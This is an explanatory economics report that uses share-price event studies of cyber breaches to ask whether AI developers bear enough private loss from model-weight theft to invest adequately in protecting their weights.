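# Share-price and reputational penalties for cyber breaches as a measure of AI developers' incentive to prevent weight theft

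## Why breach penalties are used to measure a firm's incentive to protect itself

A breach penalty is any loss that investors, customers, employers or authorities impose on a firm or its executives because intruders broke into the firm's computer systems. The share price may fall, customers may leave, a regulator may fine the firm, or the board may dismiss the chief executive. Economists have measured these losses for more than two decades, mainly at large listed companies, partly because a firm that stands to lose a lot from a breach has reason to prevent one without government pressure. If the likely losses are small, someone else may have to give the firm a reason to protect itself.

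The same question now arises for companies that develop AI. They most need to guard their model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that encode its core capabilities (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given suitable hardware and software. A ChatGPT customer, by contrast, sends questions to OpenAI's model over the internet and never receives its weights. Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a developer's unpublished weights, for example by an employee who smuggles them to a rival on a drive. Would a developer's own losses from weight theft be large enough to make it protect the weights as well as society would want?

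Nobody knows from experience what penalty an AI developer would face for weight theft. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said in a 2024 talk, however, that he expected it had already happened. Penalties for other kinds of breach are therefore the nearest available evidence, and applying them to weight theft requires some economic reasoning.

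### Private cost and external cost

The private cost of a breach falls on the breached firm and its owners, while the external cost falls on others, such as customers, other firms or the public. The 2014 breach of Home Depot, the American hardware chain, caused both. Intruders used a supplier's login to reach the company's payment terminals and compromised about 56 million cards. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) puts Home Depot's private cost at about $200 million after insurance, for credit monitoring, extra call-center staff, an investigation, better security, fines and legal fees. Card issuers had to refund customers for fraud and replace the cards. At $8 a card, a figure from the Credit Union National Association, this external cost came to roughly $440 million.

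A firm internalizes a cost when it bears that cost itself, which gives it a reason to avoid it. If a court had made Home Depot repay the card issuers in full, for instance, the company would have internalized their $440 million loss. It may have internalized part of that loss, since it settled with the affected credit unions in 2017. Any money it paid them counts among its own losses, so the figures for its losses and the issuers' may overlap. Insurance reduces the cost a firm internalizes. It covered about $100 million of Home Depot's $300 million gross loss, which weakened the company's incentive to prevent breaches unless its premiums later rose to match.

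The intruder's identity can also matter. A state-attributed breach is one that a government, the victim or investigators have publicly blamed on a state or its agents. In December 2014, for example, the FBI named North Korean hackers as the intruders at the film studio Sony Pictures. AI developers find states the hardest attackers to keep out.

Weight theft would also have both private and external costs. The developer could lose a lead that it had spent years and a great deal of money building. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists two external harms among the reasons for stronger protection: a thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale, and a rival country could erase years of technological disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that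 push developers toward careful deployment. Very little of the external harm would show up in the developer's accounts.

### How much a firm will spend

Suppose a firm spends an amount s on security. Write p(s) for the chance of a breach at that level of spending, and L for the firm's private loss if a breach happens. The firm's expected bill is then

s + p(s)L

and a firm that looks only to its own account chooses the s that makes this sum smallest. It keeps spending as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss. It stops where −p′(s)L = 1, where −p′(s) is the amount by which the last dollar lowers the chance of a breach.

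Society also bears the external loss, E. Its total cost is s + p(s)(L + E), which is lowest where −p′(s)(L + E) = 1. Each extra dollar normally reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before it, so whenever E is above zero, society's cost-minimizing level of spending is higher than the firm's.

In an invented example of the gap, a breach costs the firm $100 million and everyone else $800 million. If the firm spends s million dollars on security, the chance of a breach is p(s) = 0.4/(1 + s/10). That chance is 40 percent with no spending and 20 percent with $10 million, and each additional million reduces it by less than the one before.

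| Security spending ($m) | Chance of a breach | Firm's expected bill ($m) | Society's expected bill ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 | 360 |
| 10 | 20% | **30** | 190 |
| 20 | 13.3% | 33.3 | 140 |
| 30 | 10% | 40 | 120 |
| 50 | 6.7% | 56.7 | **110** |
| 70 | 5% | 75 | 115 |

The firm stops spending at $10 million, although $50 million would be best for society. The managers' choice is correct for the firm, because the extra $40 million would save it only about $13 million in expected losses. The extra spending would also save other people about $107 million, but the firm does not count that saving when it decides how much to spend.

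For an AI developer, s covers more than the security budget. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council, told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. Sehjal Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that such steps could slow the development of models. Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states might take a third of an AI company's budget, and he thought a company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that did not. If s is anywhere near that figure, L has to be very large for a developer to choose that level of protection out of self-interest.

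### The externality argument

Economists call a cost that one party's choices impose on others a negative externality. In February 2018, the Council of Economic Advisers argued that externalities "would lead firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity". "Rationally" here means, as in the example above, that firms weigh their own costs and benefits correctly and still spend less than the social optimum.

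The Council described several ways the harm from a breach spreads beyond the firm. Customers and employees suffer when thieves take their personal data. Firms with similar businesses can suffer too. In the seven trading days after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed its breach in 2017, shares in its competitors TransUnion and Experian fell by more than 18 percent relative to the market, probably because investors expected consumers to freeze their credit files and regulators to step in. Attackers can also use poorly secured products to attack third parties. In 2016 criminals took over internet-connected household and office devices that still had factory passwords, and used them to swamp Dyn, a company whose services kept Twitter, Netflix and other sites reachable. The makers of such devices had skimped on security to keep prices down, and the harm fell on Dyn and the users of those sites.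 An attack on a firm that runs critical infrastructure could cause the most widespread harm.

The Council suggested penalties and incentives that would make firms bear these costs, such as mandatory disclosure of breaches. In the notation above, a fine or a duty to compensate moves costs from E to L, which brings the firm's stopping point closer to society's.

These arguments establish the direction of the gap but not its size, and even the direction depends on how attackers behave. If an attacker wants any one of several similar targets and takes the easiest, a firm that improves its security partly diverts the attacker to another firm. Firms can then end up spending too much on security as each tries not to be the easiest target. This may be somewhat relevant to AI, where several developers hold models of similar ability.

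*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also finds mixed results, using a formal model in which one provider licenses a language model to several competing firms. Accidents with the language model cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider gains from making it safer only through the fees it can negotiate, so it captures only part of the benefit and may invest too little. Competition, however, generally led the licensed firms to invest more in safety than would have maximized the industry's profit. The curve linking investment to accidents has the same mathematical form as one in the standard model of security spending, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. But the accidents are everyday ones, such as toxic output or bad legal advice, so the results apply to weight theft only by analogy.

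### A small penalty, or a small share of the harm

A small breach penalty is evidence that a firm has too little reason to protect itself only if the penalty is small relative to the total harm from the breach.

If E is zero, the firm in the table still has a loss of $100 million and still spends $10 million, but that is now exactly the socially optimal amount. If the firm's loss is instead $900 million and everyone else's is $8.1 billion, the firm spends $50 million, five times as much as before. The socially optimal amount is then about $180 million, so the firm underinvests badly even though the penalty is severe.

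Share prices alone cannot separate these cases, because they reflect only shareholders' losses. The Council of Economic Advisers found that breaches of personal data reduced the affected firms' market value by only about 0.56 percent. It believed that such theft "mainly represents an externality", for which firms lose little market value. That may well be right, but the fall would also be small if the theft had done little harm to anyone, and choosing between the two explanations requires a separate estimate of E. Such an estimate exists for Home Depot, which bore a little under a third of the combined cost. For weight theft, E depends largely on what thieves would do with the model, and nobody has data on that.

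### From measured penalties to weight theft

The argument that AI developers have too little reason to guard their weights usually rests on a chain of four steps:

1. The penalties that researchers measure approximate L, the firm's private loss.
2. L is small.
3. Firms therefore have a weak incentive to prevent breaches.
4. Weight theft resembles the breaches that researchers have measured, so AI developers have a weak incentive to prevent it.

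Each step can fail while the others hold.

Measured penalties may be a poor guide to L. The Council called the share-price reaction to news of a breach the "least subjective" measure of a listed firm's loss, because a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect it to earn. A fall should therefore include even costs that accountants struggle to measure. But investors can react only to breaches they know about. Firms often fail to notice intrusions by states, and the theft of a company's research can stay hidden for years. The firm may then lose sales to a competitor that has its designs, without any announcement that would let researchers measure the share-price reaction.

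L can be small as a share of a firm's market value but large in dollars. Across the 290 incidents in the Council's sample, losses averaged 0.8 percent of market value and $498 million per incident. The median was $15 million, so a few very large losses account for much of the dollar average. Because the rule s + p(s)L is measured in dollars, a loss that shareholders barely notice can still justify a large security budget.

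A small L does not necessarily mean a weak incentive, either. Managers may fear for their own jobs, or the law may require protection regardless of how much the firm stands to lose. Conscience may also matter. Ladish observed that most people and companies do not want bad things to happen, and that weights are valuable property in any case. He judged existing incentives strong enough for developers to reach level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, which means protection against capable criminals, and perhaps for some developers to reach level 4. He did not think they were strong enough for level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

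Developers' conduct has been roughly in line with his judgment. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Reuters said it could not verify this (*OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Daily Sabah), but Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that August that its protections were insufficient against the most sophisticated state hackers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (reported by Gupta). Weak incentives would explain the shortfall, but so would technical difficulty, since some of the necessary technology may take years to develop.

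Extra spending may achieve almost nothing against a determined state. In that case −p′(s) is close to zero, society's preferred spending is also low, and there is no underinvestment to correct, however large E is. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called this pessimism reasonable in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* but argued against it, singling out model weights as a good target for protection.

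The weakest part of this argument is probably the assumption that weight theft resembles the breaches in the data. Many of those breaches exposed information about customers, whereas a thief who copies weights takes the firm's own asset, which RAND calls the "crown jewels". In the Council's sample, theft of intellectual property cost firms more than ten times as large a share of their value as breaches of personal data did, but the sample included only five such thefts, so the comparison is fragile. Stolen weights might also be worth less than they seem. Toby Ord (2025) pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if most of the cost of an advanced model comes from running it, a thief who wants to use it widely still has to pay most of that cost.

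## How an event study turns a share-price change into an estimated loss

Most estimates of L, the breached firm's private loss, come from event studies, which use the change in a firm's share price around an announcement to estimate how the news affected the firm's value. The method has had roughly the same form since the late 1960s, according to *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997). *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) credits Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues with first applying it to cyberattacks, in 2003.

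If a firm's shares fall 3 percent on the day it announces a breach, some of that fall may be due to a drop in the whole market. An event study subtracts the return the share would probably have earned without the news from its actual return, and attributes the difference to the news.

### From the announcement to a dollar loss

The researcher first identifies the day the market first learned of the event (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023, *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*). For a breach, that can be long after the intrusion. Equifax detected its breach in July 2017 and announced it on September 7. Its shares fell 13.7 percent over the next trading day, which a study dated to July would have missed. Some firms announce after the stock market closes, so the days researchers count, called the event window, usually include at least the announcement day and the day after.

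The researcher then needs a benchmark for how the share normally behaves. The usual one is the market model, a straight line that relates the share's daily return, R, to the market's return, Rm:

R = a + bRm + e

Here a is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and b is its sensitivity to the market. A share with a b of 1.2 typically moves 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. The term e covers everything else that moves the share that day. The researcher estimates a and b from an earlier period, often 120 or 250 trading days, that ends before the event window so the breach cannot distort them.

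The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus the return that the model predicts:

AR = R − (a + bRm)

The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window.

A hypothetical firm worth $20 billion has an a of 0.02 percent and a b of 1.2. It announces a breach on day 0, while the market happens to be falling.

| Day | Market's return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
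|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.52% | −0.10% |
| 0 | −1.50% | −1.78% | −3.28% | −1.50% |
| +1 | −0.50% | −0.58% | −0.88% | −0.30% |
| Sum | −1.50% | −1.74% | −3.64% | **−1.90%** |

The estimated loss is the CAR times the firm's market value before the window. Here that is 1.9 percent of $20 billion, or $380 million. Without the market adjustment, the estimate would be $728 million.

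### Testing the result against zero

Shares also move for reasons unrelated to the market or the breach. Suppose this firm's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1.5 percent. Over three days the standard deviation is 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6 percent, so a CAR of −1.9 percent is not unusual. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of $1.4 billion to a gain of about $640 million.

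Researchers therefore learn little from a single firm unless its shares collapse. MacKinlay considers tests on one event unlikely to be useful, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, treat results for single firms as case studies. Researchers instead average the CARs of many breached firms, so unrelated movements largely cancel. With 100 firms, the standard error of the average (its likely margin of error) is 2.6 divided by √100, or 0.26 percent.

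The t statistic is the average CAR divided by its standard error. If the 100 firms also averaged −1.9 percent, the t statistic would be about −7.3. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its t statistic is beyond ±1.96, which would happen by chance only about 5 percent of the time if breaches had no effect on average.

### What the loss includes

The $380 million is how much the news lowered investors' estimate of the present value of all the cash the firm will earn for its shareholders. It includes expected fines, lawsuits, lost sales, repairs, better security and any increase in the cost of raising capital.

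Investors weight each of these by how likely it is. If they see a 10 percent chance of a $500 million fine, the possible fine lowers the firm's value by about $50 million on the day of the news, long before a regulator decides.

The estimated loss includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect the firm to pay for it. Suppose thieves use the stolen data and cost the firm's customers $600 million, and investors expect courts to award those customers $60 million. The firm's market value falls by $60 million, and the other $540 million is not in the CAR. If some customers leave in anger, the share price also reflects the profit the firm will lose on them, which may be very different from the harm they suffered.

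Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, describe an abnormal return as a measure of the unexpected change in the wealth of a security's holders. It excludes whatever investors had anticipated, because the price already reflects it. A study of share prices also leaves out any loss to the firm's bondholders, but it includes the effect of anything else investors infer from the announcement. If a breach convinces them that the managers are careless in general, the shares may fall by more than the breach itself will cost.

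### Choices that change the estimate

Researchers disagree about how long the event window should be. The Council of Economic Advisers counted from the day of disclosure to seven days after it, and suspected that even this was too short for smaller firms, whose shareholders are mostly individuals and may react slowly. But a longer window includes more unrelated news. For the invented firm, the standard deviation of the CAR rises from 2.6 percent over three days to 4.2 percent over eight. Over a year of 250 trading days it is about 24 percent, which is too large for a loss of 2 percent to be detectable.

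The estimated loss can depend heavily on the length of the window. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a 2025 revision of the 2024 study that has not been peer reviewed, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found an average CAR of about −0.8 percent over three days but near zero over eleven, because the shares had risen in the days before the news. They suggest that the rise reflects the rapid growth of technology firms, which make up much of their sample. It could also come from a fault in the benchmark, although they found the same pattern with several benchmarks. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that a similar rise in the shares of firms about to join the S&P 500 index disappeared when they used synthetic control. This method compares each group of firms with a portfolio of other shares that matched its past returns.

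Studies that follow shares for a year can also mislead if they compound the returns, as an investor's gains would compound, and compare the result with an index. A share that rises 10 percent and then falls 10 percent ends up 1 percent down, while an index that stays flat loses nothing, although both have an average return of zero. Single shares swing more than indexes, so the comparison can show a loss even when the event had no effect.

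Over a few days, the choice of benchmark usually makes little difference. Shares earn only about 0.05 percent on an average day. Kothari and Warner note that even a large error in b therefore has a small effect compared with the 1 percent or more that short studies typically report. The Council of Economic Advisers subtracted the market's return from the share's without estimating a and b. It called this the market model, but MacKinlay calls it the market-adjusted return model and recommends it only where necessary, such as when there is no earlier period from which to estimate a and b. In the worked example, this method would change the CAR from −1.90 to −2.14 percent and the loss from $380 million to $428 million.

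The benchmark matters more when the market is moving sharply. If the researcher's b is too low by 0.2, a market fall of 0.5 percent creates an error of 0.1 percentage points, but a fall of 6 percent creates an error of 1.2 points, which is more than the average CAR in most breach studies. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reexamined a study that had found large effects of political connections when the government announced a new Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. Daily returns exceeded 6 percent on several of the days studied, and the effect disappeared when they used synthetic control. Breach studies have less of this problem because they average over incidents from many years, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The errors cancel less if firms tend to announce breaches in particular market conditions.

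Other company news, especially quarterly earnings, can be just as misleading. MacKinlay studied 600 earnings announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index. Better-than-expected earnings raised the shares by an average of 0.97 percent on the day, relative to the market model, and disappointing earnings lowered them by 0.68 percent. Those movements are about as large as the average effect of a breach, so researchers who didn't exclude them could easily mistake one for the other. The Council of Economic Advisers therefore dropped every breach announced within seven days of an earnings report.

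### Corrections for volatility and correlation

The simple test can make a result look more certain than it is, because it measures the noise in share prices on ordinary days. Shares usually swing more around important news, and the swings differ between firms, since one breach may prove harmless and another disastrous. Statisticians call this event-induced variance. If it doubled the standard deviation of the CARs in the 100-firm example from 2.6 to 5.2 percent, the t statistic would drop by half, from −7.3 to about −3.7. The usual remedy, which Boehmer, Musumeci and Poulsen developed in 1991, is to estimate the noise from the spread of the breached firms' own returns during the event window.

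The simple test also assumes that the firms' abnormal returns are independent of one another. In practice many breached firms belong to the same industry and some announce at about the same time, so one piece of industry news can move several of them together. This is cross-correlation, and it means that 100 firms supply less information than 100 unrelated ones would. Kolari and Pynnönen's 2010 correction multiplies the standard error by

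√(1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. Even a tiny r matters when n is large.

Maréchal and colleagues applied both corrections to 126 incidents at 48 firms. Their benchmark added two factors to the market model, one for firm size and one for accounting value relative to market value. The average correlation was only 0.012, but with 48 firms that raises the standard error by about a quarter. The average CAR was −0.84 percent, with an uncorrected t statistic of −2.58. Correcting for cross-correlation brought the t statistic to −2.10, still significant at the 5 percent level. Correcting for event-induced variance as well brought it to −1.23, which is not significant. If breaches had no average effect, chance would produce a result at least that extreme about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the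 uncorrected figure.

The corrections change only the uncertainty around the estimated loss, which is still 0.84 percent. By a rough calculation, a t statistic of −1.23 is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.2 percent to a gain of 0.5 percent. The study is therefore not evidence that breaches cost shareholders nothing.

The uncorrected evidence was also weaker than the study suggests. The text describes the result as significant "well below the 1% level", but the table shows significance at about the 1 percent level at best. In the larger sample of 167 incidents, the uncorrected t statistic was −1.86, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Older results may also be fragile. The Council of Economic Advisers reported a t statistic of −2.35 for its average loss of 0.8 percent, and its description of the method mentions neither correction. If the corrections reduced that t statistic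 by the same proportion as in the study, it would be about −1.1.

### Average and median losses

The Council's average loss was $498 million, but the median was only $15 million. When the Council removed the top and bottom 1 percent of incidents, about three at each end, the average fell to $338 million.

The average loss is in principle the right figure for a firm deciding how much to spend on security. If nine breaches in ten cost $15 million and the tenth costs $5 billion, the median loss is $15 million but the average is about $514 million. A firm that planned around the median would ignore nearly all of its expected loss.

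The average is hard to estimate when it depends on so few cases. One check is the sign test, which ignores the size of the losses and counts only how many firms had a negative CAR. If 60 out of 100 did, the test statistic is (0.6 − 0.5) × √100 / 0.5, or 2.0 in absolute value, which is barely significant. The test assumes that rises and falls are equally likely when there is no breach, and MacKinlay warns that this may not hold for daily returns.

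Averages in dollars also give the largest firms most of the weight. A random 1 percent dip in a $500 billion company counts as a $5 billion loss, the same as the total collapse of a $5 billion company. The average firm in the Council's sample was worth $65 billion and the median firm $12 billion, so some of the gap between the average and median losses probably comes from the size of the firms rather than the severity of their breaches.

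## What share prices do after a breach is announced

In most studies, a breached company's shares do between 0.2 and 0.9 percent worse than expected in the first few days after the news. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 63 studies, which together covered 20,936 announcements, the overall fall was significant, and its size depended on the type of breach, the date, the country and the size of the firm. The pooled studies probably cover far fewer than 20,936 separate breaches, because several research teams used the same list of American incidents, compiled by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group.

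The best-known estimates are close to the 0.8 percent average loss that the Council of Economic Advisers reported for its 290 incidents. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) found an average three-day CAR of −0.76 percent for 113 announcements of attacks in which outsiders took personal information. The average in their revised version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), is −0.768 percent. Maréchal and colleagues found averages between −0.74 and −0.89 percent, depending on the sample and benchmark, but none was significant after both of their corrections.

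Studies with larger samples have found smaller losses. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found a fall of 0.15 percent on the day of the news and 0.30 percent over three days, using 776 reports of attacks on US companies. Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *HACKED*, found a fall of about 0.25 percent across 1,716 events worldwide. In 2019, Richardson, Smith and Watson found an average loss of less than 0.3 percent across 827 breaches at 417 US companies. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2021), who describe that result in *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets*, studied 44 European breaches and found no significant loss except in Spain.

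| Study | Sample | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 290 incidents at 186 firms, 2000–2017 | −0.8% over eight days |
| Kamiya and colleagues (2018) | 113 announcements by US-listed firms, 2005–2014 | −0.76% over three days |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents at 73 North American firms, 2012–2022 | −0.74% over three days, not significant |
| Richardson, Smith and Watson | 827 breaches at 417 US firms | A loss of less than 0.3% |
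| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 news reports on US firms, 2012–2022 | −0.30% over three days |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 events worldwide, 2011–2022 | −0.24% on the day and the day after (apparently per day) |
| Ford and colleagues | 44 breaches at European firms, 2017–2019 | +0.1% over three days, not significant |

### Where researchers find their breaches

Much of the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 percent probably comes from how researchers collect events. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, and Akyildirim and colleagues, both used RepRisk, a commercial database that scans the news for incidents that could harm a company's reputation. RepRisk marks whether an issue is new for the company, and 584 of the 776 US reports concerned issues that were not new. Some of those reports may have told investors little they didn't already know. The worldwide sample also includes privacy violations that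 companies committed themselves, such as selling customers' data, and articles that mention a company without clearly blaming it.

Maréchal and colleagues were much more selective than the Council of Economic Advisers. They started with 106,248 headlines about cybercrime, kept only the first report of each incident and, for most companies, required at least two months between incidents. They then checked the remaining headlines by hand. The Council required only seven days between stories about the same company, so a breach that stayed in the news for weeks could enter its sample more than once. Its average might have been somewhat larger without such repeats.

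The companies also differ in size. The average firm in the US RepRisk sample was worth $206 billion, about three times as much as the average firm in the Council's sample. A breach that costs $500 million lowers the value of a $65 billion company by 0.8 percent, but that of a $206 billion company by only 0.24 percent.

Richardson, Smith and Watson's low figure may have another cause. They compared each breached company with similar companies that had not reported a breach, whereas most researchers use a market index. Ford and colleagues suggest that this explains the small result, and note that a 2007 study that also used control firms found no significant loss. Their explanation is plausible because Kamiya and colleagues found in 2021 that successful attacks also lower the share prices of other firms in the victim's industry. If the control firms' shares fall too, subtracting their returns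 from the victim's understates what its shareholders lost.

### Evidence from mandatory filings

Company filings are a newer source of events that does not depend on journalists. Since December 18, 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that matter to investors, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material.

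Block, in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025), studied filings made between 2023 and 2025. Share prices fell on average, and they fell further at smaller companies. However, Block measured the change in price from the day before the filing to five trading days after it, without subtracting the market's return. At an average gain of 0.05 percent a day, a share would rise by about 0.3 percent over that window, which is as large as the whole effect of a breach in some of the studies above.

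There are also few filings to study. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counts 26 companies that had reported an incident under Item 1.05 by February 2025. If each share's daily noise were 1.5 percent, as in the previous section's example, the average return of 26 firms over six days would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a true loss of 0.8 percent would usually go undetected.

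Companies' use of Item 1.05 has also changed. According to Debevoise, a flurry of companies filed in early 2024, saying the incident had not materially affected their finances. In May 2024 the SEC clarified that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, while 26 used Item 8.01, a voluntary category. Later Item 1.05 filings should therefore describe worse incidents on average, so a larger fall in share prices after them would not necessarily mean that investors had become harsher.

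### What the attackers took

The clearest evidence that the type of data matters comes from Kamiya and colleagues. The average CAR was −1.12 percent when attackers took Social Security numbers, bank details or card numbers, and +0.73 percent when they took other personal information, such as email addresses, driver's license numbers or medical records. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level, and it grew to 2.4 percentage points after the researchers controlled for industry and year. The rise in the second group is probably noise, because the averages imply that the group included only about 22 of the 113 announcements.

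Maréchal and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar findings. One, from 2003, found significant losses only when a breach exposed confidential data. The other, from 2017, found that thefts of payment card data hurt share prices more than other breaches did.

Breaches of financial data lower share prices so much partly because they lead to lawsuits, refunds and fines, but these direct costs are too small to explain the whole fall. Kamiya and colleagues found in 2021 that shareholders' losses were much larger than the companies' out-of-pocket costs, especially where sales growth later suffered. For example, the retailer Target announced in December 2013 that intruders had taken the data of almost 70 million customers. According to Kamiya and colleagues, its shares fell by almost 2.2 percent that day, cutting its market value by about $890 million, while the breach-related expenses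 it later reported came to $292 million. A fall of 2.2 percent in a single company's shares could have other causes, so the comparison is only an illustration.

Board oversight also seems to matter. In the 2018 paper, companies whose boards did not explicitly oversee risk lost 6 percentage points more than those whose boards did. The gap is surprisingly large, and boards that don't oversee risk may have other traits that investors dislike. Still, the result fits the idea that a breach costs a company money partly because it reveals how the company is run.

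Maréchal and colleagues also found that data breaches were the most damaging of the eleven types of incident they tested, with a CAR of about −1.3 percent, an average loss of $1.9 billion and a median loss of $105 million. The result was significant at the 10 percent level with one estimation method and at the 5 percent level with another. But if no type had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43 percent chance that at least one of the eleven would look significant at the 5 percent level. The finding is more believable because Kamiya and colleagues reached a similar one with different data. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, had no significant effect.

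The Council of Economic Advisers got nearly the opposite ranking. Data breaches cost firms only 0.56 percent in its sample, while attacks that flooded a company's website with traffic cost 2.41 percent and malicious software cost 2.37 percent. Thefts of intellectual property and incidents linked to states, which later sections cover, also cost more than data breaches. However, the averages for flooding attacks and malware are based on only five and 15 incidents, respectively. The Council also sorted incidents by the words in their headlines, and a headline about a data breach may not show whether the thieves took card numbers or email addresses. More than half of the incidents went into an "other" category, with an average loss of 0.33 percent. Kamiya and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide for personal data.

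### Sector and size

Researchers disagree about which industries' share prices fall most. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies in finance, energy and retail lost 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points more than other companies. Kamiya and colleagues also found larger losses in finance, as well as in transportation and communication. But Maréchal and colleagues found no sign that financial firms were more sensitive, and Ford and colleagues saw little reaction among European financial firms. Block found no evident difference between sectors.

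Maréchal and colleagues single out health care, with an average loss of 5.2 percent. The evidence for this figure is weak, because its t statistic is only about −1.6 and most of the firms in the sample are technology companies. In a different version of the analysis, data breaches at health care companies had an additional loss of about 7 percent, but that result was significant only at the 10 percent level. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 findings of Kamiya and colleagues, who put medical records among the types of data whose theft did not lower share prices.

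The results for company size are more consistent. Kamiya and colleagues, Block, and Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali all find that smaller companies tend to lose a larger share of their value. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali split their companies at median assets. After attacks that national or international media reported, the smaller half lost 0.79 percent over three days and the larger half lost 0.06 percent. The smaller companies in these studies are small only relative to other listed companies.

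The Council of Economic Advisers found the same pattern among large companies but not among the smallest. It grouped companies by where their size would rank them on the New York Stock Exchange. Those in the top tenth lost 0.89 percent, those in the next tenth 1.12 percent and those in the tenth below that 1.72 percent. Companies smaller than these lost less. The Council thought that their shareholders' slower reaction, milder breaches or fuller insurance might explain this.

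Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also report that companies with above-average scores for their data privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than other companies. They think investors feel betrayed when a company with a good reputation fails. Another possible explanation is that companies with the most sensitive data write the strongest policies, and the sensitivity of their data causes the larger loss.

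### Whether investors have become harsher

Many people expect share prices to react more strongly to breaches than they used to, because investors now understand cyber risk better. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded the same from its own sample, in which the average loss rose from 0.53 percent in 2000 to 2013, which was not statistically significant, to a significant 1.01 percent from 2014 to January 2017.

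But the Council did not test whether the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. Its figures imply a t statistic of about 0.7, which is well within what chance could produce. The earlier average was very imprecise, so the true loss before 2014 could easily have been 1 percent too.

Other researchers have found a change around the same time. Akyildirim and colleagues detected no effect before 2016 and a negative effect in every year from 2016 to 2022. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali split their sample at June 2015, when the US government's personnel office disclosed a breach that turned out to involve 22.1 million records. They found almost no reaction before that date and a loss of 0.33 percent after it, although only 81 of their 776 reports came from the earlier period. Both studies use RepRisk, so they are not independent evidence. Maréchal and colleagues, who used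 a different news source for 2012 to 2022, found no trend.

Older studies suggested that reactions were getting weaker. One from 2011 found smaller losses for breaches after the September 11, 2001 attacks than for earlier ones. The evidence as a whole doesn't support a steady rise in the penalty. It may have increased in the mid-2010s, but even recent averages are below 1 percent in most samples. The pandemic made little difference in the US RepRisk sample, where the three-day loss was 0.32 percent before 2020 and 0.26 percent from 2020 to 2022.

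### First and repeated breaches

A second breach could hurt a company more than the first, because it suggests that managers have not fixed the problem, or less, if investors already expect the company to have breaches. Researchers have found both results. Two studies found larger losses after repeat breaches. In the 2018 study by Kamiya and colleagues, companies attacked again within a year lost 2.9 percentage points more than others, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Akyildirim and colleagues found that share prices fell 0.29 percent after repeated events and 0.16 percent after new ones.

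Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found the reverse, with an average three-day loss of 0.79 percent after a company's first attack and 0.14 percent after later ones. They used the same database as Akyildirim and colleagues over nearly the same years, so the disagreement suggests neither result is robust. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two losses has a t statistic of about 1.8, just short of statistical significance.

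Different definitions of a repeat may explain some of the conflict. Kamiya and colleagues counted only attacks within a year of the previous one, when investors would remember it and the company would have had little time to improve. RepRisk's label covers any issue the company has faced before. A very large technology company might have dozens of such reports, and each would barely move its share price.

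### How long the fall lasts

Most of the fall happens within a few days. In the sample of Maréchal and colleagues, share prices declined for up to three days after the news and then moved roughly in line with the benchmark. Kamiya and colleagues found an average loss of 0.76 percent over three days, 1.06 percent over five and 1.08 percent over eleven. Prices did not recover in the first week in either sample.

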